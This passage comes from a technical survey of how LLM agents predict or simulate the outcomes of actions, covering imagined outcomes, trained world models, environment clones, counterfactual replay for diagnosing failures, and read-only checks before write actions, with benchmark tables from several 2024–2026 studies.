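| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Purpose of the action | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Imagined outcome | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Imagined outcomes, shuffled | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True outcome, flipped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| True outcomes, shuffled | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| True outcome, new objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
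| True outcome | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

Notes giving the true outcome of each action raised accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 points. Notes with outcomes the models imagined changed it by between −1.2 and +0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The models were clearly using the notes, because flipping or shuffling the true outcomes lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 11.5 points, but they could not write notes that improved their own choices.

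But no simulator could match the full benefit of the true outcomes. When the agent opens a drawer, the true outcome lists what is inside, which may appear nowhere in the agent's history. On the 572 decisions where the best action was to look somewhere new, true outcomes added 18 to 21 points. When Chen and Chen hid the newly visible objects and kept only the effect of the action, the overall gain fell to 7.2 points for Llama and about 2.5 for the larger models. This smaller gain is a fairer target for a simulator that has the rules of the game but not the contents of the drawers, and self-simulation did not reach it either.

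### Imagining that an impossible action works

The main problem was predicting executability, meaning whether an action can run at all. If an agent in ALFWorld tries something impossible, the game replies "Nothing happens." and the agent loses a step, but models often predict that the action will succeed.

In one decision, Llama's task is to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It is at a garbage can and has just found the CD there, so the best action is to take it. Without notes on outcomes, Llama scores that action highest, at 7.34, and gives 6.82 to "go to garbagecan 1", which is useless because it is already there. When Llama imagines the outcome of that move, it writes that it arrives and sees the CD. This sounds like progress, so the move's score rises to 7.47 and Llama chooses it. When Llama is given the game's real reply instead, "Nothing happens.", the score drops to 5.04.

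Llama imagined success for 86% of the impossible actions, including every move to its current location and 95% of the attempts to move an object it was not holding. Qwen imagined success for only 25% and Gemma for 27%, though Gemma also imagined a new arrival in 98% of the moves to its current location.

All three models were poor at predicting which objects they would see, with F1 scores of 0.16 to 0.18 out of 1. After allowing for whether a model would have chosen correctly without notes, Chen and Chen found that accuracy about objects had a weak effect for Llama and none for the other two, while accuracy about whether actions could be executed predicted a correct choice for all three. When Llama correctly predicted whether each of the four actions could be executed, its notes raised its accuracy by 10.7 points. Notes with at least one error about executability lowered every model's accuracy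 on average.

Qwen and Gemma usually judged correctly whether an action could be executed, but they gained nothing from the notes either, apparently because they were already using this knowledge. Without notes, they chose an impossible action in fewer than 4% of decisions. Both models also flagged the impossible action in their notes more often when they already ranked it last. Qwen did so in 84% of those decisions and 62% of the others, and Gemma's figures were similar.

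Prompting the models to check an action's preconditions first cut the share of impossible actions they imagined as successes to 32% for Llama, 11% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. But accuracy barely changed, rising 1.3 points for Qwen and falling slightly for the other two. Llama also overcorrected, predicting that a quarter of the possible actions would fail. An agent that blocks any action it expects to fail would wrongly reject these. When Chen and Chen instead used the game to correct the models' errors about whether actions were possible, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama, 2.1 for Qwen and 2.3 for Gemma.

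### Why imagined outcomes can still help over a whole task

The same kind of note did help over whole games. Chen and Chen had Qwen and Gemma play 134 new games of up to 40 steps. At each step, the model proposed up to four actions, wrote a note on each, scored the actions and took the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of games each model completed.

| How the agent chose | Qwen | Gemma |
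|---|---|---|
| Ran its first choice, with no scoring | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Scored actions without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Purpose of each action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| What the agent last saw at each place | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Imagined outcomes | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| True outcomes | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Imagined outcomes raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, slightly above its rate with true outcomes. When Qwen went somewhere new because it had imagined the object it needed there, the object was there 32% of the time. Without notes, a first visit revealed the object 16% of the time, so the guesses improved the search even though most were wrong.

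The notes also helped the agent repeat itself less. When Qwen imagined going back to a place, it usually wrote down what it had seen there before, which made it easier to tell when returning was pointless. Returns fell from 39% to 32% of its moves between places, and the average game shortened from 17.3 steps to 13.7.

Much of this benefit needs no prediction. Notes that only recalled what the agent had last seen at a place, or stated that it had not been there, raised Qwen's success to 87.3%, accounting for 6.0 of the 9.0 points gained. Chen and Chen conclude that an imagined outcome mostly puts what the agent already knows next to the action it concerns, so the model does not have to search a long history for it. When they shuffled Qwen's imagined outcomes among the actions, its success fell to 76.1%, below its result with no notes.

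In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it checked shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then checked all twelve shelves again and never finished. With imagined outcomes, it pictured a watch on the armchair and another on the dresser. The armchair had none, and Qwen never checked the dresser, which did have one. But the guesses led it away from the shelves, and it found a watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps. The scoring prompt included only the last ten steps, which may be one reason the agent without notes searched the shelves again.

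The results for single decisions and whole games are compatible. Half of the single decisions came within the first three steps of a game, when there was little history to recall. The planning program that graded them also had access to every object's location, so it marked a sensible guess about an unopened drawer as wrong if the object was in a different one. Over a whole game, the history gets longer, and a reasonable guess can be useful even when it is wrong.

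This also fits the failed ALFWorld runs that Jiang and colleagues examined, where the agent had mostly overlooked information already in its context. In the dinner bill example, a note beside each payment request that repeats the guest's last message could remind the agent of a cancellation it had overlooked. The note wouldn't help if the agent had never opened the messages.

The evidence is weaker for whole games than for single decisions. Qwen completed only four more games with imagined outcomes than with recalled ones, and each condition ran once, so imagining may add nothing beyond recall. Imagined outcomes raised Gemma's success by 6.0 points over scoring actions without notes. That gain only made up for the harm done by scoring bare actions, since Gemma did just as well when it ran its first choice without scoring.

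### Predictions that bring in new knowledge

A prediction helps more when it contains information the choosing model lacks. When Chen and Chen gave Llama the outcomes Qwen had predicted for the same actions, Llama's accuracy on single decisions rose by 5.0 points, and its share of impossible choices fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. Qwen's predictions did not help Gemma, which already had about as much knowledge as Qwen. Llama's predictions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 2.5.

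Training is another way to add knowledge. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a separate world model for an agent they call WMA. A language model attempted 870 invented tasks on WebArena's simulated websites, which produced about 14,000 examples, each with a page, an action and the page that followed. A program listed the elements each action added, deleted or changed, and a language model turned each list into a short description. The world model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, learned to predict that description from the page and the action.

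The agent chooses an action â from its k candidates by

â = argmax V(I, o, aᵢ, õᵢ), over i = 1, …, k,

where I is the user's instruction, o is the current page, õᵢ is the predicted change after action aᵢ, and V is a second trained model that estimates progress towards the goal.

On 200 WebArena tasks, the agent succeeded on 18.0% with no predictions, 17.5% with predictions from an untrained model and 22.0% with the trained world model. The untrained predictions made no real difference, and Chen and Chen found much the same two years later for single decisions. A world model trained to write out the whole next page did worst, at 14.5%, probably because most of a page stays the same after a click and the few changes are easy to miss. The difference between 18.0% and 22.0% is only eight tasks, but on the full set of 812 tasks the trained world model raised success from 9.4% to 13.5%.

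Even the trained world model predicted things that should not have been there, such as products the shop did not sell. This happened in 42% of the 50 wrong predictions that Chae and colleagues examined. They also showed the agent the predicted outcome of one action and asked it to revise that action. On map tasks, this raised success only from 11.6% to 13.4%, while comparing several actions raised it to 22.3%.

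To help an agent compare actions, a prediction has to show how their outcomes differ. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a world model to make such predictions. The world model describes the result of one action. A judge then sees the description and two real pages, one produced by that action and one by a different action from the same starting point. The world model earns a reward if the judge picks the right page. The judge doesn't see the action or the starting page, so it has to choose using only the description.

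After this training, the judge was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 47.8%, no better than chance, for a world model that had learned from the same data to reproduce the next page. The first model's predictions also helped GPT-4o complete tasks on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. GPT-4o succeeded on 13.9% of tasks when it picked one action at a time, 21.8% when it proposed five and ranked them, and 28.5% when it ranked them with the predictions. Slightly more than half of the total gain therefore came from proposing and ranking without a world model. The comparison didn't include a placebo note, so some of the remaining gain could come from having any extra text about each action.

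Imagined steps can also help an agent find useful memories. In *MENSA* (Chang, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), the model keeps writing after its next action, inventing the few actions that follow and their results. The system searches the agent's past experience for episodes whose goal matches this forecast, adds others that began in a similar situation, and puts both kinds in the prompt. It does not score the forecast.

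For example, an agent making sugar water has just poured sugar into a cup. It imagines adding water and mixing. It uses this forecast to retrieve an earlier episode in which it first turned on a sink, so it does that next. The agent can retrieve the right memory even if some details of the forecast are wrong.

With GPT-4o-mini, MENSA scored 70.3 out of 100 on ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments. The best earlier method, SSO, which collects reusable skills from past attempts, scored 54.5. On a NetHack task that requires crossing lava, MENSA scored 50, compared with 10 for SSO and 20 for Reflexion, in which the model writes down lessons from its failures. Of the forecast lengths tested, three steps worked best. Longer forecasts became less relevant or gave the model more information than it could use.

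MENSA's results support imagining outcomes, but much of its benefit seems to come from memory. Chang and colleagues tested the parts separately with Llama-3-8B on ScienceWorld. The full system scored 45.0, which was 3.6 points higher than a version without the forecast that retrieved only episodes that began in a similar situation. That version scored 41.4, about the same as SSO's 41.6.

### Giving the agent an accurate simulator

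Agents can have trouble using foresight even when they have an exact simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a copy of the environment as an optional tool. On each turn, the model could try an action in the copy and read the result, or act for real. The four sets of tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, walking to a target in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The table shows average results for six of the models. Usage is the share of tasks in which the model tried the simulator at least once.

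| Model | Usage | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and two improved by one or two points. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its score fell the most. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four sets of tasks. More calls to the simulator were also associated with more failures, although this may be partly because a model that is already stuck runs more simulations.

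The transcripts suggest that agents had trouble deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. Some kept replanning without making progress. Others ran a simulation only to confirm an action they had already chosen, which rarely led them to a better one. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

In Chen and Chen's experiment, a fixed software planner showed the models the true outcome of every candidate action, and their choices improved by 8 to 11 points. In the experiment with the optional tool, each model had to decide when to simulate, which actions to try and when to stop. These added decisions probably explain much of the difference in results, though the models and tasks differed too.

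The models in the tool experiment are now old, and newer ones may well handle the tool better. The best of the tested models already showed some promise, with GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rising from 77% to 89% when it had the simulator. A better simulator would not have helped the models that Qian and colleagues tested, because the one they had was already exact.

### Which prediction errors change a decision

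A prediction can be wrong in many ways without affecting what the agent does. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) studies this in a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world. Six affect the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key. The other six are distractions, such as the position of a wandering object.

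Wang and colleagues added random errors to a perfect simulator and varied how much of the error fell on the numbers that mattered and how much on distractions. When all the error was in the distractions, the total error was 0.151 and the agent reached the goal in 97% of attempts, as often as with the perfect simulator. When most of the added noise was in the numbers that mattered, the agent succeeded in only 37% of attempts, although the total error was almost the same, at 0.152.

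They propose a measure that counts only the relevant errors. For a prediction of H steps, it is the average of

(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ(ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²,

where ŝₜⱼ is the predicted value of number j at step t, sₜⱼ is the true value, and the weight wⱼ is zero for anything that can't affect the decision. Giving all twelve numbers equal weight turns it back into the ordinary total error. Across 55 simulators, the new measure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with success, compared with −0.25 for total error.

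However, the researchers had put errors into 48 of the 55 simulators. Among the other seven, which had learned from data, neither measure reliably identified the better ones. Another simulator, outside the 55, had learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small. But when the agent picked up the key, the simulator predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key". The true value was 1, and going through the door required at least 0.5. The simulator therefore predicted that every plan that went through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. An average over all moves hides a mistake like this because the crucial event is so rare. Llama made a similar mistake at the garbage can, except that it predicted an action would work when it would not.

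Which errors matter also depends on the task. A colour that had been one of the distractions showed which of two goals was safe in a second task, and success fell from 97% to 82% with a simulator that often got the colour wrong. Looking further ahead increased the harm, because each predicted step started from the errors of the one before. Errors in the distractions did no harm, however many steps were predicted.

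An agent can also ignore predictions that seem doubtful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, found that noisy predictions made an agent's actions less accurate than no predictions, while perfect ones made them more accurate. Their system, WorldEvolver, measures confidence from the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens of its prediction:

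confidence = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

The agent sees the prediction only if this value reaches a threshold. But the formula measures how sure the model was of its wording, so a familiar but wrong sentence, such as "You arrive at garbagecan 1", could still get through. WorldEvolver also stores the real results of earlier actions and writes rules from its own mistakes, so later predictions are based partly on evidence from the environment.

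In the dinner bill example, the outcome that matters is whether everyone who receives a request owes the money. An agent could still ask the absent guest for $30 even if it correctly predicts that the app will accept all four requests.

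## Trying alternative actions in a copy of the environment

When software can copy the environment, an agent can run an action in the copy and see the result, instead of predicting it, before choosing what to do in the real environment. A copy also lets a developer go back to an earlier point in a failed run, change one action and see whether the agent then succeeds. Both uses depend on how faithfully the copy reproduces the original, including its random events.

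### Comparing an action with three alternatives

Fu, Ding and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents’ Actions* (2026), built an agent that does this in Crafter, the survival game. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, plans an action. The system then clones the game and tries three alternatives in the clone: doing nothing, doing the opposite (right for left, destroy for build) and taking a random valid action. If the planned action earns reward r and the alternatives earn r̃₁, r̃₂ and r̃₃, the score is

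score = (1/3) Σ σ(r − r̃ᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and a tie gives 0.5. If the score is 0.5 or less, the model receives the rewards and the score and chooses again.

Two small cases show how the rule behaves.

- The planned action earns 1, and the alternatives earn 0, 0 and 2. The three terms are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27, so the score is about 0.58 and the action stands, although the clone has just revealed a better one.
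- All four actions earn the same. Every term is 0.5, so the score is exactly 0.5 and the model has to choose again, although nothing better turned up.

The first problem comes from averaging. If two alternatives had a value of 0, the third would need a value above about 4.2 before the agent reconsidered. The agent could avoid this by comparing the planned action with the best alternative, and could also fix the problem with ties by revising only when that alternative is strictly better.

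Ties are probably common, because the score counts only the immediate reward and an ordinary step in Crafter, such as walking towards a tree, usually earns nothing. A needless revision requires an extra call to the model, which may well pick the same action again. The short horizon is a more serious limit, because walking towards the iron and walking away from it earn the same reward on the next step, and the agent can't use the clone to find out which is better.

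Crafter has 22 achievements, and the overall score is a kind of geometric mean of the success rates sᵢ, in percent:

exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1.

The score rewards managing a wide range of achievements, even unreliably. An agent that always manages 11 of the 22 achievements and never the other 11 scores about 9, while one that manages each of the 22 half the time scores 50. The table gives the scores that Fu and colleagues report.

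| Method | Training steps | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Planning | 1 million | 20.4 |
| The same without the clone's trials | 1 million | 17.8 |
| The same without the causal diagram | 1 million | 16.4 |
| The same without either | 1 million | 15.6 |
| Causal-aware LLMs | 1 million | 18.9 |
| Achievement Distillation | 1 million | 21.8 |
| SPRING | none | 27.3 |
| Human experts | none | 50.5 |

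For the causal diagram, a second part of the system, the model lists what matters in the current scene and draws arrows from causes to effects, such as from a skeleton to the player's health. The diagram contributed more than the trials, which added 2.6 points. Some of the trials' gain may come from giving the model a second chance to choose, since the comparison has no version in which the model reconsiders without the clone's results.

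Trying alternatives helped this agent play Crafter. The full system beat the causal baseline, which relies on fixed causal knowledge, by 1.5 points, and by 2.5 points after five million steps (36.1% against 33.6%). But two other listed methods, Achievement Distillation and SPRING, score higher at one million steps or fewer. Fu and colleagues group these two with the human and rule-based references because both exploit knowledge of the game or structured rewards.

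### Chance before and after the action

Crafter is partly random, as are most environments of interest. If an agent tries each action only once, a better result may be due to luck rather than a better action.

Before the agent acts, the question is interventional, and tonight's luck hasn't happened yet. The natural remedy is to run each action several times with fresh random numbers and average. A cheaper one is to give every action the same random numbers, so that luck which affects them equally cancels out. The variance of the difference between two results A and B is

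Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If each result has variance 1, the difference between two results has variance 2 when the runs use separate random numbers. If sharing random numbers raises the covariance to 0.8, the variance of the difference drops to 0.4, and the agent needs about a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

A question asked after the action about how this particular case would have gone under a different choice is counterfactual. To answer it, the rerun has to keep the same random factors as the original run.

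A software copy of an environment can repeat the same random events if it includes the state of the random number generator. The generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and each random event uses the next numbers in the sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated tool-use task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They then continued from each state with a fixed, correct policy, so that no model's choices could add variation.

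Copies of a state that started from the same seed always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the original had already used part of the random sequence, and the copies did not resume from the same position. Once the snapshot stored that position, the copies matched the original in all 24 states. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault. Comparing only final grades would also have missed it, because the policy retried failed calls and earned the same grade every time.

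Nobody can save the noise in a physical system, but it can be inferred from what happened, as Farzaneh and colleagues did for the 5G base station. Inferring the noise improved both the predicted data rates and the agent's written reports. In each of 100 cases, a language model compared three candidate reports with the true counterfactual report. It chose the report with inferred noise in 92 cases, the one from a fresh emulator run in 8, and the one from a fresh simulator run in none.

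### A set of answers with a guaranteed miss rate

A single estimate gives no warning when it is wrong. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore add a method called conformal counterfactual generation, which returns a set of possible reports and controls how often the set contains no good one. It works like this:

1. Draw a plausible value of the noise, run the simulator on the changed request, and have the model write a report.
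2. Keep the report if its quality score is at least λ₁ and its similarity to the reports already kept is at most λ₂.
3. Stop when the best report in the set has a quality score of at least λ₃. Otherwise, draw again.

The three thresholds come from n calibration cases in which the true counterfactual report is known. For each candidate setting, the system counts the cases N in which the set contains no good report. If the user will tolerate a miss rate of ε, it computes

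p = Σ C(n, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, N.

The p-value is the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were ε. With 20 calibration cases and a tolerance ε of 20%, a setting with no misses gets p = 0.012, and a setting with one miss gets p = 0.069. At a cutoff of 5%, only the first passes. Checking many settings requires a stricter cutoff, because one of them could pass by luck. If none passes, the system declines to answer.

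The resulting guarantee is

P(miss rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted risk that the calibration itself misleads. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the user can be 95% confident that no more than a fifth of future sets will lack a good report, provided that future cases resemble the calibration cases. It is a promise about many cases, and the set for any one of them may still be wrong.

Farzaneh and colleagues used 150 cases for calibration and 150 for testing. The observed miss rate stayed close to the chosen tolerance. When they instead drew a fixed number of reports, from one to ten, they either missed too often or drew more than necessary. They also varied the realism of the simulator's radio channel over four levels. More realistic simulators gave more accurate counterfactuals, and the method needed fewer surplus draws. The guarantee can therefore still hold with a crude simulator,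 because calibration measures how often the simulator misses, but finding a good answer takes longer.

The calibration cases are the difficult requirement to meet because they need true counterfactuals. Farzaneh and colleagues got theirs from the emulator, but an operator can't rerun a physical network with the same noise. The guarantee would apply to a physical network only to the extent that the emulator resembles it. A language model also decided which reports counted as good.

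### Keeping corrections that passed a test

An agent can also use a copy of the environment after a mistake to find out what would have worked, and then remember it. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system built for tasks whose results can be checked by a program, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics.

Suppose an agent has to find everyone aged at least 18, and it writes a database query with the condition age > 18, which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system changes only that condition, to age >= 18, and runs the edited query on the same database. If the checker confirms an improvement, the system stores both versions, their results and a condition for reusing the correction, which here is that the new request includes the boundary value. A later request for people "strictly above 18" doesn't meet this condition, because age > 18 is correct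 for it.

The gain from an edited action a′ over the original a, both run from the same state s, is

Δ = U(H(s, a′)) − U(H(s, a)),

where H is the checker and U turns its feedback into a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of tests passed. The system may store an edit if Δ exceeds 0.05. A code change that passes six tests out of ten instead of five qualifies, with Δ = 0.1, even though the program still doesn't work.

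The system tries at most four edits per failed action and keeps at most 200 records. On a later task, the unchanged language model drafts an action, the system retrieves up to three relevant records, and a small trained network selects at most one to show the model.

The stored corrections raised the success rate of the open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. Pu and colleagues added them to both ReAct agents, which alternate reasoning and action, and Reflexion agents. The next table shows the gain in percentage points over the same agent without the corrections, averaged over mathematics, coding, database queries and SAT puzzles.

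| What the system does | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Stores edits without testing them | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| Tests edits but stores nothing | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Tests edits and stores them | +18.5 | +8.2 |
| Stores tested edits, retrieves them at random | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Stores tested edits, shuffles them among decisions | −1.1 | −0.9 |

The method in the second row is the closest to simply trying alternatives in a copy during the task. It helped, but storing the results more than doubled the gain. The last two rows show that a correction that is right in the situation where the system found it can be useless or harmful in others.

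The conditions for reuse prevented much of the harm. On tasks designed to look like an earlier one but require a different action, 11.8% of the records the agent used made things worse. When Pu and colleagues removed the conditions, the figure rose to 34.2%. In 120 paired runs on formal verification, the full system solved 17 tasks that had failed without memory, but failed 11 that had succeeded without it.

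How far these gains extend depends on the checker. Programmers have test suites and mathematicians can have proof checkers, but everyday questions, such as who came to dinner, have no equivalent. The database checker compares each result with a reference answer, which a real user wouldn't have. Even where a test suite exists, it can omit the case that matters.

### Replaying a failed run to test a diagnosis

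Suppose the agent has charged all four guests, and a developer thinks it failed because it never read the messages. The developer can test that diagnosis in a copy of the apps by restoring the moment before the first payment request, replacing the request with a search of the messages, and letting the agent continue. If the agent now asks three guests for $40 each, the result supports the diagnosis.

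*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated such tests for teams of agents in which one agent plans and instructs the others. The system splits a failed run into attempts, one for each new plan. For every attempt, a language model suggests what went wrong and rewrites the plan or an instruction accordingly. The system then restores the checkpoint at the step being changed, inserts the new text and runs the team from there three times.

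A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed, the system checks whether the agents followed the new instruction. When they followed it in at least two reruns, the diagnosis is partly validated if they also made substantial progress on the task, and refuted if they did not. The other cases are inconclusive. The table shows the results for three sets of web and research tasks.

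| Task set | Attempts tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

One refuted diagnosis was that the team had failed because the web-browsing agent didn't find a data file. The agent had already opened that file, and when it was told to open it, it did so and the team failed again. In an inconclusive case, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen, so the rerun couldn't show whether the diagnosis was right. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, the system solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

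The point at which a run is changed affects whether the rerun succeeds. On the mixed GAIA tasks, 17.6% of the reruns succeeded. When the model instead criticised the final answer and tried again, it repaired none of the 26 failed tasks, because by then the run had moved too far from the original mistake. The agents ran on GPT-4o, so the rates are old, but the procedure doesn't depend on the model.

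A rerun may also succeed because the agent happens to do better the second time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure this with a placebo. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and names a step t and one replacement action a′. The system restores the state before that step, runs the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times. It does the same with the agent's original action aₜ. The score is

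repair = success rate after a′ − success rate after aₜ.

The tasks simulate the back office of an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock. In one failed run of 44 steps, the final email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 diagnosing models rewrote that email in a way that made all five reruns succeed. With the agent's original email, only one rerun of five succeeded, so these models scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. Three of five reruns succeeded with the original refund and none with the changed one, so it scored −60.

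Across 62 failures, replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. That is about as high as the best success rate in Ma and colleagues' web and research tasks, though the systems are too different for a direct comparison. Because a run can succeed on replay even when the action is unchanged, a repaired run alone is weak evidence for a diagnosis. After subtracting the placebo, the models' average scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. No two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort.

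Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one of them, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards and 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. Its live interventions came early, and 81% of them made the agent read something. The agent then had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

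*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also reruns the agent. It draws a new action at a given step from the agent's usual distribution and measures how the outcomes shift. The paper validates the method on synthetic models whose true causes are known, so it is still unclear how well the method works on real agents.

### Diagnoses that nobody runs

Many systems that use the language of counterfactuals never rerun anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have a language model read the record of a failed run, draw a diagram of which steps depend on which, and write corrected versions of the steps. The model then predicts the final answer if the first i steps had been correct and the rest had stayed as they were. The credit for correcting step i is

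ΔSᵢ = Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁,

where Sᵢ measures how similar the predicted answer is to the true one. So the system needs the true answer, and the outcome of each correction is imagined, with the weaknesses that imagined outcomes have elsewhere.

On the Who&When benchmark, the system agreed with human annotators about the decisive step in 44.8% of short runs, compared with 32.3% for the strongest earlier method. On long, hand-collected runs, which average 52 steps, the figures were 20.7% and 16.7%. Most of the improvement came from organising the record into a diagram. The part that predicts the effects of corrections raised overall accuracy only from 30.1% to 32.7%, and it increased the time per run from 32 seconds to 300.

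Agreement with annotators is a doubtful standard. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and found the labels uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several attempts, each with its own mistake, and in some the labelled step had no clear error. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on actual repairs but would have ranked first if the score had been agreement with the other models about the decisive step.

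Reading a record is still useful for deciding what to test. *VERSE* (2026), which reruns recorded programming tasks, finds that reading identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened. A developer can have a model read the record and suggest a few steps where the failure likely happened, then use replay to choose among them.

### What a copy has to contain

A copy of an environment needs to include what the environment holds in memory as well as its files and database, because the contents of memory can change what an action does. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs. With the declared random seed, 42 runs reproduced the original's printed output, database changes and grade. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 did.

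Most of the mismatches came from the expiry times of login tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in, and were harmless for a rerun of fixed code. The two methods reproduced 66 and 70 runs when printed text was not compared. But a live agent reads that text and could react to it.

One pair of replays matched in all three respects but behaved differently afterwards. The agent had logged in 20 times. One replay produced 20 different tokens, and the other produced the same token each time. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to add a playlist with the first one. This worked in the replay with different tokens. In the other replay, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app refused the request. The app keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing the databases could not have shown the difference. However, Liu and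 Lu found no mismatches in a pilot with 12 cases from another set of tool-use tasks.

A developer can check a copy by running the same actions in it and the original and comparing every result. Canale and Soulis similarly rerun all the earlier actions before each intervention and require every observation to match the record exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no check of this kind in DoVer or in several other systems that rerun agents, so some of those systems' repairs could reflect errors in restoring the environment. When the agent's model runs on a company's servers, the developer may be unable to control the model's randomness, but can run both versions repeatedly and compare success rates.

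Saving the state can take considerable engineering. Ma and colleagues could not use published logs of agents' messages, because messages alone don't contain enough information to restart a run. They had to collect new failures with a checkpoint at each step, and adding checkpoints to two existing agent systems took substantial work. Saving the state is even harder when agents run at the same time or inside software that hides its state.

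Payment requests and emails sent during a trial must not reach anyone real, so the copy of the environment also needs stand-ins for the bank, the mail server and the people at the other end. The stand-ins for people are the least reliable, because someone has to decide in advance how a recipient would respond to a mistaken request.

Many of the systems that agents use have no copy, because a user can't clone a bank, a shop's website or a friend's inbox, and the companies that run them seldom offer a full duplicate. A developer can sometimes build a simulator of the relevant part, like the one for the 5G network. Otherwise, the agent can imagine outcomes or read the live system. Even with an exact copy, the agent needs to read the live system, because the copy shows the environment at only one moment. For example, a guest may cancel after the agent has made the copy but before it sends the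 real request.

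## Looking for evidence against an action with read-only checks

An agent can check whether a guest cancelled by opening the user's inbox directly, without needing a copy of it. Read-only checks like this do no harm, so the agent can run many before each write action. The hard part is deciding what to read, because an agent that looks only for signs that its action is right may find plenty of them and still be wrong.

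### Pausing each write action

Jiang and colleagues designed their system, ACCORD, around two common failures they had found in agents' runs. Agents either never gathered a necessary fact or overlooked one already in context. Some failed to gather facts because they found the right note or document but wrote code for the format they expected without opening it. Others checked only the apps they already knew. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from every app, deleted it from one and never looked at the rest. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook facts that lie many steps back or in the middle of a long reply full of irrelevant fields.

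ACCORD checks each write action at the moment the agent proposes it. Suppose a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, and the shopping cart already holds three other things from earlier browsing. The loop then runs like this:

1. Pause. The agent proposes code that orders everything in the cart. The software recognises a write action and holds it back.
2. Probe. A second model, the grounding agent, receives the task, the history and the waiting code. It looks for evidence in the history first, then makes read-only calls for anything missing. Here it would list the contents of the cart. The software blocks any write action that the grounding agent attempts.
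3. Approve or reject. An approved action runs. After a rejection, the system deletes the attempt from the agent's history, adds what the grounding agent observed, and lets the agent try again.

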